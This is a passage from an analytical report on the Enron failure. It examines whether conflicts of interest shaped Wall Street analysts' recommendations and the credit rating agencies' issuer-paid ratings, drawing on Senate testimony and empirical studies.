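It probably helped the skeptics that Enron's bankers didn't pay them, but that can't be the whole reason they were right, because the investors who valued Enron at $60 billion were risking their own or their clients' money, and many had their own analysts. One portfolio manager who held the shares told McLean he was "somewhat afraid" of them. Senator Robert Bennett, a former chief executive, told the analysts' hearing that he had seen analysts fall in love with a company and, with complete conviction, lose their own firms huge sums.

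Chanos and Off Wall Street differed from these buyers mainly in treating accounts they couldn't understand as a reason to stay away. They compared Enron's profits with the capital and cash behind them, while the buyers looked at growth in reported earnings and took the rest on trust. A short seller could act on such doubts more easily than an analyst who had to keep publishing forecasts for Enron, but any investor was free to sell.

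### Overpriced or insolvent?

Nearly all of this concerned the price of Enron's shares, not whether the company could pay its debts. Off Wall Street valued the shares at $30 each. McLean's figures imply about 880 million shares, so at that price they would have been worth roughly $26 billion in total, twice Enron's debt of $13 billion. Someone who accepted the whole Off Wall Street report in May could still have considered the lenders safe.

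By late October Enron's lenders no longer looked safe. The shares closed at $13.88 on October 29, almost 60 percent lower than two weeks before, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron's credit rating slips another notch* (2001). That made them worth about $12 billion in total, less than the company's debt. A share price is a noisy signal about default, but when a company's shares are worth less than its debt, its lenders have lost most of their cushion. Moody's lowered Enron's rating by one notch on October 29.

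Bond prices showed more directly that many bondholders had evidently stopped thinking of Enron as investment grade before the agencies did. When Moody's cut Enron to Baa3 on November 9, Enron's long-term bonds rose. Oil & Gas Journal's *Moody's downgrades Enron but not to junk bond status* (2001) explained that investors had expected a cut to junk. Hopes for the merger with Dynegy also lifted the bonds, so the rating accounts for only part of the rise.

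Egan-Jones had reached that view two weeks earlier. Egan (2005), in *The Role of Credit Rating Agencies in the Capital Markets*, gave senators a dated list of his firm's Enron ratings. The firm's rating matched S&P's in April 2001 and fell one notch, to BBB, on June 27, four months before Moody's first cut. On October 26 the firm lowered Enron to BB+, the top junk grade, 33 days before the three big agencies cut it to junk. Egan was a founder of the firm and had been seeking NRSRO status for it since 1998, so he had strong reason to present its record favorably. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, said he had an ax to grind, but it also placed the firm's cut to junk about a month before the collapse.

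Egan-Jones didn't foresee the bankruptcy in the summer either. Its June rating was still investment grade, and it raised Enron from BB- to BB when Enron and Dynegy announced their merger. Six days before the bankruptcy, its rating was back at BB-, three notches below S&P's. But Egan-Jones rated Enron junk a month before the agencies that had a right to Enron's private figures, which it did not have. One company is too small a sample to show that agencies paid by investors do better in general, and researchers have since studied that question across many issuers.

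## Did conflicts of interest keep analysts recommending Enron?

Conflicts of interest probably helped keep Enron's recommendations high, but the evidence is much stronger for Wall Street as a whole than for the analysts who covered Enron. Fees, bonuses and access to managers all encouraged favorable ratings. In 1998 Enron used its fees to punish Merrill Lynch for a lukewarm rating. No documents have surfaced showing similar pressure behind the recommendations of autumn 2001, when firms with little or no Enron business were also recommending the shares.

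### From fees to recommendations

Banks earned little from research itself. They made larger profits from underwriting, which means selling a company's new shares or bonds to investors, and from advising on mergers. Enron needed a lot of both. It sold securities about 30 times in 2000 and 2001, according to staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. Between 1997 and 2001, it hired advisers on 43 completed mergers and similar deals, according to Merrill Lynch (2002). J.P. Morgan may also have earned as much as $100 million from gas trades with Enron that worked like loans.

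A company with so much business to give is unlikely to choose a bank whose analyst criticizes its shares. The SEC looked at nine investment banks in 2001 and found that analysts at six of them warned the company and the bank's own dealmakers before changing a recommendation. A J.P. Morgan memo from March 2001 told analysts to make the changes a company asked for or explain why they could not. Feygin, the bank's Enron analyst, testified that the memo applied only to its London office.

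Analysts felt the same incentive through their pay. Bonuses made up most of their income, perhaps more than 75 percent. At the February 2002 hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Senator Thompson asked the analysts whether their pay depended in any way on investment-banking profits. Feygin said no, but after Niles of Salomon and Gross of Lehman said that their bonuses depended on their firms' overall profits, including those from investment banking, he agreed that his did too. Gross had already told the committee's staff that his bonus also reflected how much he helped Lehman's bankers. That is a stronger incentive than a share in a huge bank's profits, because any one client contributes little to them.

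An analyst who annoyed a company could also lose its help. Thomas Bowman, who headed a professional association of analysts and fund managers, testified that companies ignored critical analysts' questions on conference calls, stopped returning their calls, complained to their employers and sometimes sued them. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, cited a survey in which 61 percent of analysts said they had experienced retaliation for negative research, such as threats of dismissal or a pay cut. Under Regulation FD, companies could still give smaller details to analysts they liked.

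### The banks' stakes in Fastow's partnerships

Several banks had invested in the partnerships that Fastow ran. Press reports put Wachovia's investment at $25 million, Merrill's at $22 million, Credit Suisse First Boston's at $15 million, and Lehman's and Citigroup's at $10 million each. Enron stock backed some of the entities, so the investors had a reason to want a high share price. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, testified that Fastow had been "almost somewhat threatening" and had told banks they would lose Enron's business if they did not invest.

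These stakes probably did not influence the analysts directly. To prevent illegal insider trading, banks use an internal barrier, known as a Chinese wall, to keep confidential information from their analysts. Feygin, Niles and Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston all testified that they had not worked on the partnership deals. Senator Carl Levin then raised evidence that Enron had secretly guaranteed one of the partnerships against losses. All three agreed that they would have counted such a guarantee against Enron.

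Levin only inferred that the banks knew about the guarantee, but some bankers did know that Enron was misleading analysts. *Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2002) quotes a J.P. Morgan banker's email about the disguised loans: "Enron loves these transactions because it can hide debt from its equity analysts." Those analysts included J.P. Morgan's own. Coffee said the banks' silence about the partnerships showed how the wall between bankers and analysts can injure public investors. Here the bank's interests may have caused harm by keeping its analyst ignorant, without anyone needing to influence his opinion.

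All four analysts denied under oath that their banks' business or Enron itself had influenced their recommendations. Launer said he had never felt pressure from Enron or from any banker, and Feygin said he had complete freedom. The committee's staff cited no document that contradicted them. Still, an analyst who felt no pressure could have been biased, and nobody had a reason to pressure an analyst who already liked Enron.

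### Merrill Lynch and its neutral analyst

John Olson, the Merrill analyst who covered Enron, had rated its shares only "neutral" since at least July 1997. In April 1998 Enron left Merrill out of the group of banks that would handle its sale of about $750 million of new shares. Two Merrill bankers, whom CNN/Money (2002) named as Rick Gordon and Schuyler Tilney, complained in a memo to Merrill's president, Herbert Allison. According to Levin, they wrote that Enron's decision was "based solely on the research issue" and was meant to show how "viscerally" its managers felt about Merrill's research. The Irish Times' *Merrill Lynch replaced analyst sceptical of Enron* reported that Tilney ran Merrill's energy banking from Houston and was married to a senior Enron executive.

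The bankers asked Allison to call Enron. He did, and Merrill joined the sale as a co-manager in May, while Olson's rating was still "neutral". Merrill tried to please Enron in other ways. In *Opening Statement of Senator Susan M. Collins*, Collins (2002) said that Merrill executives had at least three times sent Enron's chief financial officer internal lists of the calls Olson had made to clients about the offering. Levin asked why an analyst was "peddling stock" at all. *Senator Says Merrill Lynch Helped Enron 'Cook Books'* (Oppel, 2002) reports that Olson conceded this was a "legitimate interpretation, unfortunately". He added that nobody who knew his history with Enron expected him to endorse the shares warmly.

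Olson left Merrill in August 1998. His successor, Donato Eassey, started in November with an "accumulate" rating, which is more favorable than "neutral". In January 1999 Tilney told Allison by email that Enron's "animosity" had "dissipated" and that Enron had given Merrill business that should bring in at least $45 million in fees.

It is still unclear whether Olson lost his job because of Enron's complaint, and the evidence for a link is mostly the timing. Merrill said it had consolidated its research department, and one of its officials testified that the departure was "not in any way connected" to Enron. Olson told Oppel that the consolidation was "entirely news to me", but his severance agreement kept him from saying more. Tilney invoked his right against self-incrimination and did not testify.

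Merrill Lynch had a good defense of the upgrade. Olson himself chose "accumulate" when he began covering Enron at his new firm in October 1998, a month before Eassey did. The word may not have meant the same at both firms, but Eassey's rating could well have been honest. That does not excuse the earlier episode, in which Enron withheld fees over a rating and Merrill's president raised the matter with Enron. Other analysts at Merrill could infer that an unwelcome rating might lose the firm business. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, where Launer then worked, led an Enron share sale that year, apparently the one involved in the Merrill dispute.

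Merrill argued that Enron was too small a client to matter, since it paid about $8.2 million a year in investment-banking fees, or 0.2 percent of Merrill's total. But in an internal loan request that Collins quoted, Merrill's bankers put revenue from Enron at $40 million in 1999 alone. They may have counted more kinds of income, or exaggerated to get the loan approved. In any case, Enron mattered much more to some employees than to the whole firm. According to Levin, Merrill documents described Enron as the key to its Houston office.

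The hope of future fees affected other decisions at Merrill. In December 1999, at Enron's request, Merrill paid $7 million for a stake in three barges that carried power generators in Nigeria. The deal let Enron report about $12 million in extra income that year. Levin said Enron had secretly promised to find a buyer for the stake within six months and to give Merrill a 15 percent return, so the purchase was really a loan. Merrill denied any guarantee, but agreed that it had done the deal "largely to build our relationship with Enron". One of its executives had noted the risk that Merrill would "aid/abet" the manipulation of Enron's income.

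### Lehman's frozen "strong buy"

In late October 2001, Lehman gave Gross confidential information about the planned merger, bringing him "over the wall" to help with its work for Dynegy. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that his job was to judge how investors would react and to help plan Dynegy's examination of Enron's finances. Under its policy, Lehman froze his rating at "strong buy" because a sudden change could have revealed the merger talks.

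The freeze explains the unchanged rating better for the first two weeks than for the rest. The committee's staff wrote that an analyst in this position must stay silent until the deal becomes public or the parties abandon it. Enron and Dynegy announced the merger on November 9 and it collapsed on November 28, but the rating stayed in place until December 7. J.P. Morgan also advised Enron on the merger, but it told Feygin only a few hours before the announcement, and he could publish again afterwards. Lehman may have had good reasons to keep Gross silent for longer, since the companies kept renegotiating and he may still have known things the public did not. But by using its Enron analyst on an Enron deal, Lehman left its other clients without his advice for about six weeks while Enron was failing.

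### The emails about internet stocks

Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, found much clearer evidence that some analysts did not believe their own ratings, but the ratings were of internet companies, not Enron. His office spent ten months investigating Merrill's internet analysts, whose published ratings from 1999 to 2001 were never worse than neutral. In private, the analysts called one company a "piece of junk" and wrote that another had "nothing interesting" about it "except banking fees". When bankers haggled over a rating, Henry Blodget, who led the group, threatened to start rating stocks "like we see them".

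The emails also connected ratings to pay. Blodget told his managers that his group had worked on 52 deals worth $115 million to Merrill, and his minimum cash bonus then rose from $3 million to $12 million. Merrill paid $100 million to settle the case in May 2002, and a wider settlement with other banks followed in 2003.

Merrill was one of the 15 firms that covered Enron, so the emails make it more plausible that banking shaped its Enron rating too. The emails don't show what Eassey thought of the company. The closest thing to evidence of similar private doubts about Enron is Chanos's recollection that analysts called it a "trust me" story, but Launer and Niles did not confirm this.

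### What the studies found

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested for the same bias across many companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations from the bank that had led each sale with those from other brokers. The lead banks' picks did worse, the opposite of what we would expect if closer knowledge of the companies had helped their analysts. These analysts also issued about 50 percent more "buys" than others in the first month in which they could publish. The same banks generally did better when they recommended companies that other banks had taken public, so a lack of skill at picking shares doesn't explain the result. It is harder to rule out that companies hire whichever bank sincerely thinks most highly of them.

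*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Analysts with accurate earnings forecasts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones were more likely to make that move. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had underwritten.

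*Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) found that independent firms' "buy" recommendations beat the banks' by almost 8 percentage points a year between February 1996 and June 2003. Most of the gap opened after technology shares peaked in March 2000, which suggests that banks were slow to downgrade companies as the market fell. However, the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations were more useful than the independents', by about 4.5 percentage points a year.

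These results give us reason to expect some bias among Enron's banks, but we can't use them to estimate how large it was. It is also unclear how much such bias hurts investors. *The Economics of Conflicts of Interest in Financial Institutions* (Mehran and Stulz, 2007) reviewed the research and found no consensus that conflicts from investment banking had systematically harmed customers. Investors who know about a bias can allow for it. Senator Collins told the analysts' hearing that Wall Street insiders understood "hold" as advice to sell quickly. Small investors who heard the word on television were less likely to know that.

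### Other reasons to say "buy"

Honest analysts can also produce very favorable ratings on average. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, found that analysts tend to start covering companies they like and drop those they dislike. This helps explain why about two-thirds of all recommendations in 2001 were "buys" and fewer than 2 percent were "sells". It explains Enron's ratings less well, since all 15 firms were still covering the company in mid-October, though some skeptics may never have started covering it.

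Enron's ratings were unusual even by Wall Street's standards. If each of the 15 firms had independently had a two-thirds chance of saying "buy", all 15 would have said it only about once in 440 cases. So either the firms had something in common, such as the same misleading accounts or the same incentives, or they were copying one another.

Senator Bennett asked the analysts about a herd mentality. Feygin replied that he would gain nothing by agreeing with everyone else, and that nothing would have been more valuable than being the first to predict Enron's collapse. Schilit, the accounting specialist, thought that analysts who disagreed with the consensus might get a good job at a hedge fund but would not advance at a Wall Street firm. Both could be right, because an analyst can gain a lot by being the only one to make a correct call but usually risks less by agreeing with the others. Herding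 is hard to separate from conflicts of interest, since an analyst has more to lose by dissenting when the company is also a client.

Launer's family finances suggest that he believed what he wrote. His sons each owned 100 Enron shares until December 2001, and his mother held an Enron bond that defaulted. An analyst who secretly expected Enron to fail would presumably have warned them. At Merrill, 96 employees invested about $16.6 million in one of Fastow's partnerships, while the firm itself invested $5 million, so these employees seem to have trusted Enron too. But owning shares is also a conflict of interest. Launer had invested $18,000 in NewPower, a company connected to Enron, before it went public, and he later recommended it.

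Conflicts of interest can also favor analysts who sincerely believe in a company. Enron could reward banks whose analysts admired it and complain about analysts who didn't, as it did about Olson. After several years of this, most of the analysts still covering Enron would be sincere admirers who could truthfully say that nobody had pressured them.

### Did firms without Enron's business do better?

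If banking business kept the recommendations high, firms without it should have lowered theirs sooner. The table sorts Thomson Financial's 15 firms by their known business with Enron. Firms marked "None known" may still have had some.

| Firm | Known business with Enron | Known rating in autumn 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | Disguised loans; merger adviser | Lowered to "long-term buy" October 24 |
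| Salomon Smith Barney (Citigroup) | Securities sales, disguised loans, partnership stake | Lowered to "neutral" October 26 |
| Credit Suisse First Boston | Securities sales, partnership stake | "Strong buy" until November 29 |
| Lehman Brothers | Securities sales, partnership stake | "Strong buy" until December 7, frozen from late October |
| Merrill Lynch | Securities sales, partnership stake, barges | Among the first to downgrade in 2001, by its own account |
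| Goldman Sachs, UBS Warburg | Investment banking or partnership stakes | Favorable on October 17 |
| Banc of America | Affiliate lent to an Enron-related entity | Favorable on October 17 |
| CIBC | Financing deals, over which it later settled with the SEC | Favorable on October 17 |
| Prudential | None known | "Sell" on October 24 |
| Bernstein | None known | Raised to "outperform" September 21 |
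| A.G. Edwards, FAC Equity, Fulcrum, Sanders Morris | None known | Favorable on October 17 |

On October 17 the two groups did equally badly, since all 15 firms recommended the shares. The later rating changes were mixed. Prudential, which had given up most of its investment banking in 2000, was the first to rate the shares "sell". But Bernstein, which had no investment bank, raised its rating less than three months before the bankruptcy. Bernstein had a possible conflict of its own, because its parent company, the fund manager Alliance Capital, was one of Enron's largest shareholders. Salomon had a lot of Enron business and still dropped its "buy" before most of the others. At least two of the last four "buys", on November 28, came from banks with Enron business, which is no more than one would expect given that nine of the 15 firms were such banks.

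There is too little data for a proper test. The staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs covers only five of the firms after October 17, and four of those had Enron business. A complete list would be of limited help, because only three firms had stopped recommending the shares by October 24. Even if all three were among the six firms with no known Enron business, that result would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

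The two groups may also have had more similar incentives than the table suggests, because a bank with no Enron business could still hope to win some. For example, Merrill's bankers complained about Olson in 1998, when Enron had just denied them business.

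## Did being paid by the companies they rated weaken the rating agencies?

Enron paid the rating agencies for its ratings, which gave them a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than the banks had. The conflict probably did little to raise Enron's rating. Each agency earned little from Enron, and Egan-Jones, which took no money from issuers, gave Enron the same rating as S&P in April 2001. The more serious problem was that the agencies collected their fees whether or not they investigated carefully. Bond rules made ratings almost unavoidable, and investors who relied on a bad rating could rarely win damages.

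### Why issuers began to pay

Until the late 1960s the agencies sold their ratings to investors. According to staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, the photocopier ruined this business, presumably because one subscriber could now copy the ratings for many others. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies it rated, and S&P did the same in 1974. This arrangement is called the issuer-pays model.

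Steven L. Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, defended the practice of charging issuers for their ratings when he testified to the senators (*Testimony of Steven L. Schwarcz*, 2002). He pointed out that an agency can rarely know in advance who will buy a new bond, and that even if it knew, it would have trouble getting each buyer to pay a share of the fee. The issuer may be the only party that can realistically pay every time.

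Moody's began charging issuers five years before the SEC created the NRSRO status, so the status can't have caused the change. But banks and insurers were already subject to rules that used ratings, and Penn Central's default on unrated bonds in 1970 may have made issuers more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure buyers.

### What Enron was worth to an agency

The agencies typically charged 2 or 3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the amount borrowed in a simple deal, and somewhat more in a complex one. Very active borrowers could pay an annual fee instead. At 2 to 3 basis points, the fee on a $1 billion bond was $200,000 to $300,000, less than 0.04 percent of Moody's 2001 revenue. That revenue was $797 million, about 85 percent of it from ratings. An issuer would have had to sell roughly $27 billion to $40 billion of bonds in a year at those rates to provide 1 percent of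 it.

Enron had $10.2 billion of ordinary debt at the end of 2000. An agency that rated all of it at these prices would have earned $2 million to $3 million, spread over the years Enron borrowed the money.

The agencies also rated debt connected with some of Enron's off-balance-sheet entities. The committee's staff did not say what the agencies charged for this, but the debt of two trusts, Osprey and Marlin, allows a rough estimate. Enron had agreed to repay about $3.3 billion for them if its share price and credit rating both fell far enough. Rating that much debt would have cost about $0.7 million to $1 million at the ordinary price, though the agencies probably charged more because the deals were complex.

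The rating agencies earned far less from Enron than the banks did, so they had much less to lose by offending it. Merrill's bankers put their firm's revenue from Enron at $40 million in 1999 alone.

### Could an issuer put pressure on an agency?

The committee's staff doubted that the agencies' conflict of interest mattered much. Issuers had to get a rating from one of a few agencies, so the agencies probably felt no need to please them. The staff even counted a "lack of conflicts" among the agencies' advantages as watchdogs.

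The staff blamed poor diligence instead. For example, when Enron refused to show separate results for its trading business, none of the agencies even suggested that it might withdraw its rating. The staff thought the agencies had little reason to try harder. Most companies are honest, so an agency that barely looks beyond the financial statements will still be right most of the time, and the agencies answered to no authority when they were wrong.

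Critics questioned whether the fees were harmless. Bruce Jones of Egan-Jones, a former senior analyst at Moody's, called them "a built-in conflict" in an article published in August 2001, months before the bankruptcy. Jones had a commercial interest in this criticism, because his firm sold ratings that the rated companies didn't pay for.

The staff's argument has a gap, because an issuer that needs a rating doesn't necessarily need one from every agency. In the 1990s a Colorado school district chose another agency over Moody's for a bond issue, but Moody's published a rating anyway. The district considered the rating too low and said it had to reprice the bonds at a cost of more than $750,000. It sued Moody's and lost. So issuers could choose another agency, but the one they rejected might be able to make that expensive for them. Schwarcz regarded the idea that Moody's set such unrequested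 ratings artificially low as only a suspicion.

Enron's history mostly supports the staff's view. Enron campaigned for a long time for a better rating, but Moody's raised its rating by only one notch, and S&P and Fitch did not raise theirs. The staff described no threat by Enron to withhold fees from an agency, whereas Enron had excluded Merrill from a share sale because of its analyst's rating. Still, poor diligence and the conflict of interest are hard to separate completely, because an agency that withdraws a rating may lose a client.

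### Reputation or a license?

Schwarcz believed that concern for their reputations kept the agencies honest. He argued that checking every issuer would cost investors too much. A few agencies can do the work more cheaply for everybody, but investors will rely on them only as long as the ratings are accurate. An agency that becomes known for bad ratings would lose its business. By custom, the issuer owes the same fee whatever rating it gets, so the agency gains nothing directly by being generous. Schwarcz concluded that the conflict of interest did no apparent harm and that more regulation would add costs without making ratings more reliable.

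He supported this by quoting a 1991 article in *The Economist*, which reported that in 20 years only one company with an investment-grade rating from Moody's had defaulted on long-term debt. He said Enron was an anomaly to the extent that it had given the agencies insufficient or fraudulent information.

That record is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts only the rating a company held when it defaulted. Moody's had cut Enron to B2 four days before the bankruptcy, so this measure would not count Enron as a failure. Schwarcz acknowledged that such figures don't show how stable ratings are, and added that a company rated A by S&P had an 88 percent chance of keeping that rating for the year. But a rating can also stay the same because the agency isn't monitoring the company closely.

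John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, gave two reasons why concern for their reputations no longer kept gatekeepers careful. Lawsuits had become less of a threat during the 1990s, and investors in a booming market took little notice of gatekeepers. He was thinking mainly of auditors and analysts. The weaker threat of lawsuits explains less about the rating agencies, since plaintiffs had rarely succeeded against them even before then.

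Frank Partnoy, a law professor who testified at the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' first Enron hearing, doubted that an agency's profits depended on accuracy at all. In his view, the agencies sell a regulatory license, because the bond rules require an issuer that wants to sell to banks, insurers and pension funds to buy a rating even if investors learn nothing from it. Only three firms could supply such a rating in 2001, and the SEC had no formal procedure for taking their status away. It proposed one in 1997 but never adopted it, and the agencies had opposed it. An agency could therefore keep its customers even if its ratings were poor. Senator Thompson said at a committee hearing that the agencies could "effectively collect a tax from companies issuing debt".

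Schwarcz's theory predicts that an agency will lose business after a conspicuous mistake, while Partnoy's predicts that it will lose very little. Moody's had a record year in 2001, with revenue up 32 percent and an operating profit equal to half its revenue, but most of that year came before the collapse, so its market value is better evidence. Senator Lieberman cited an estimate of $6.2 billion in March 2002, and the committee's staff calculated about $7.7 billion that September. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they give no sign that shareholders expected Enron to cost Moody's much.

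Schwarcz could reasonably reply that one mistake should not ruin a good reputation. But then concern for its reputation gives an agency little reason to search for rare, large frauds.

In *Tiebreaker Certification and Multiple Credit Ratings*, Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann tested three reasons a company might buy an additional rating: to give investors more information, to shop for a better grade, or to satisfy a regulation. They found support only for the regulatory motive, and the extra ratings added no significant information about credit quality. These findings fit Partnoy's argument, though they don't show that a company's earlier ratings were uninformative. They also count against the simplest version of the critics' case, in which companies shop for the most generous agency.

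Partnoy's theory can't be the whole explanation either, because some investors evidently pay for the information. The agencies sold ratings for about two decades before any regulator used them, and Egan-Jones had about 400 clients even though regulators didn't use its ratings.

### Why investors could rarely sue

In 2001 the rating agencies had little to fear from lawsuits, which might have made them more careful. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over misleading statements in the documents a company files when it offers securities. SEC Rule 436 exempted NRSROs, including the three established agencies, from this liability. An agency without that status, such as a newcomer, had to consent before a company could include its rating in such a filing, and then became liable for it.

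The agencies also argued that the First Amendment protects ratings as opinions, like a newspaper's. Fitch's general counsel called a rating "the world's shortest editorial". When a court accepts this argument, the plaintiff must prove "actual malice", meaning that the agency knew its statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. To prove recklessness, the plaintiff must show that the agency seriously doubted what it published. Failing to investigate isn't enough, even if a sensible person would have investigated. In this respect, an agency is safer if it asks few questions than if it finds something worrying and publishes a good rating anyway.

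The committee's staff objected that investors and regulators used ratings mostly as certificates, not as information, and that hundreds of laws depended on them. Unlike a favorable editorial, a good rating could be necessary to sell bonds to a pension fund. Regulation was a weak substitute for lawsuits. The SEC examined the agencies' books about every five years, but the agencies maintained that they cooperated voluntarily, and the SEC had never taken enforcement action over a rating.

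Connecticut's attorney general sued Moody's, S&P and Fitch, along with Enron's executives, banks and lawyers, for the Connecticut Resources Recovery Authority, a state agency that handles household waste. In December 2000 the authority had arranged for Enron to receive $220 million in return for monthly payments until 2012. The payments stopped when Enron went bankrupt. The attorney general said this was the first suit against the rating agencies over Enron, the Yale Daily News reported. He alleged that the agencies were negligent because they could and should have asked Enron for information that would have shown how weak it was.

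Melinda Harmon, a federal judge in Texas, considered the agencies' request to dismiss the claims in *In Re Enron Corp. Securities, Derivative* (Harmon, 2005). She rejected the idea that the First Amendment automatically protects everything the agencies publish, but found that courts had generally shielded them and that plaintiffs had not won. She considered Enron's ratings a matter of public concern because the agencies had published them to the world. She also noted that rating is far from exact and that no clear rule set how far an agency must investigate. The authority had accused the agencies of carelessness but not of doubting their own ratings, and carelessness does not meet the actual-malice standard.

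There is a good argument for limiting such claims. If every disappointed investor could sue for negligence, the agencies might charge far more or refuse to rate risky companies. The authority was only one of Enron's many creditors, and its $220 million loss was larger than Moody's 2001 profit of $212 million. But this argument supports capping damages at least as much as it supports excusing carelessness.

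The issuer-pays model may have strengthened the agencies' defense. Because issuers paid, the agencies could give their ratings to everyone, which helped make the ratings a matter of public concern. In a 1985 case that Harmon discussed, the Supreme Court gave less protection to a credit report sent confidentially to five subscribers. In 2009, another federal judge denied the usual broad protection to ratings of notes sold privately to selected investors, according to ABC News' *Ruling* (2009).

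### What happened when S&P changed who paid

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, an improvement in the bonds can't easily explain this.

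S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this lowered the bond's interest rate by about 10 basis points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

At that rate, a company with a $1 billion bond would save $1 million every year, several times the one-time fee of $200,000 to $300,000. So an issuer has a strong reason to push for a better rating, but the agency has little reason to give in to any one issuer. Rating all issuers a little generously might still be profitable, though, so the small fees from Enron don't prove that issuers' money had no influence on the agencies' standards.

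However, higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same period and reaches a more favorable conclusion. An issuer may give more private information to an agency it has hired, and some of that information will be good news. The companies that received the more optimistic ratings later earned higher profits. Agencies that had switched to charging issuers also became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, relative to agencies that investors paid.

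Two studies of other conflicts of interest found optimism that was less likely to be an honest mistake. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they gave the agency. Enron similarly arranged its finances to meet the agencies' criteria, but a company can learn to do that no matter who pays for the rating.

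*Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) found that after Moody's went public, its ratings became more favorable to issuers than S&P's, with little sign that the higher ratings were more informative. Enron doesn't fit this pattern, because the two agencies' ratings were equal from March 2000 and Moody's was the first to downgrade.

If a rating category is a full letter grade, which spans three notches, Jiang and colleagues found an average increase of a little over half a notch. The effect on Enron could have been larger, because it borrowed often and was rated in the lowest investment-grade category. But the effect would have to be several times the average to account for the three notches that separated Enron from junk at the end of October 2001.

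### Do investors get better ratings when they pay?

William Beaver, Catherine Shakespeare and Mark Soliman compared Moody's with Egan-Jones, which charged investors rather than the companies it rated. According to LaPlante's (2005) report for Stanford's business school, they found that Egan-Jones's ratings followed share and bond prices more closely and reflected good news well before Moody's did. They also found that Moody's did better with bad news and at predicting defaults. If that is right, Enron was an exception, since Egan-Jones downgraded it before Moody's did.

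Beaver and Soliman called the criticism of the agencies over Enron "misfocused". Many large institutions must sell a bond that falls below investment grade, so they prefer ratings that change slowly and don't force them to trade every time market opinion shifts. It is therefore unclear whether Egan-Jones was faster because investors paid it or because, unlike Moody's, it was not an NRSRO and its ratings had no legal force.

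Egan-Jones later became an NRSRO, which made it possible to test whether the source of payment or the legal status mattered more. Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016), in *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?*, found that Egan-Jones's ratings stayed timelier than those of an issuer-paid agency, and concluded that the source of payment mattered more. This is probably the best evidence that issuer payment slowed the agencies down, although it comes from a single investor-paid firm, which may differ from the issuer-paid agencies in other ways.

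Competition from an investor-paid agency seems to improve the ratings of agencies paid by issuers. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, apparently because S&P became more concerned about its reputation. That suggests a limited version of Schwarcz's theory, in which concern for reputation disciplines an agency more when a rival's ratings make its mistakes easier to see. Competition didn't work quickly in Enron's case. Egan-Jones cut the company's rating in June 2001, but S&P waited until November.

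Another study by Xia and Günter Strobl, summarized in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, looked at which companies S&P rated higher than Egan-Jones did. S&P's rating was more often higher when a company had a lot of short-term debt, a new chief executive or finance chief, or a history of having other agencies rate its bonds. Xia and Strobl thought S&P had the most reason to please the issuer in these cases. Enron had replaced both its chief executive and its finance chief by late October 2001, but it did so during a crisis, when ratings might differ for many reasons.

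Investors can want inflated ratings too. A fund restricted to investment-grade bonds can earn more interest if an agency gives that grade to a riskier bond. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher yields. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) presents preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from the rated company's own investors can counteract this.

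The most recent comparison, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025), found neither payment model consistently better. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay, but Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, so the source of payment can't explain the difference between those two. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often than the issuer-paid agencies and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it also reversed itself more often.

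Enron's ratings followed this pattern closely. Egan-Jones changed its rating in small steps and reversed itself, while the three large agencies made most of their cuts on a single day in November. The large agencies would probably have downgraded Enron sooner, perhaps by several weeks, if investors had paid them. But they would not necessarily have rated it any lower in the spring, when Egan-Jones saw no more risk than S&P did.

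## How much of the failure came from relying on what Enron disclosed?

Enron's deception explains much of the rating agencies' failure before October 2001. Enron hid about $4 billion of bank loans so well that the agencies could hardly have found them. With honest accounts, its rating would probably have been at the bottom of investment grade or just below. But Enron also disclosed, in language few people could follow, that one of its senior officers ran partnerships that traded with it. And the agencies kept rating Enron even when it refused to give them figures they considered essential.

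### What Enron hid

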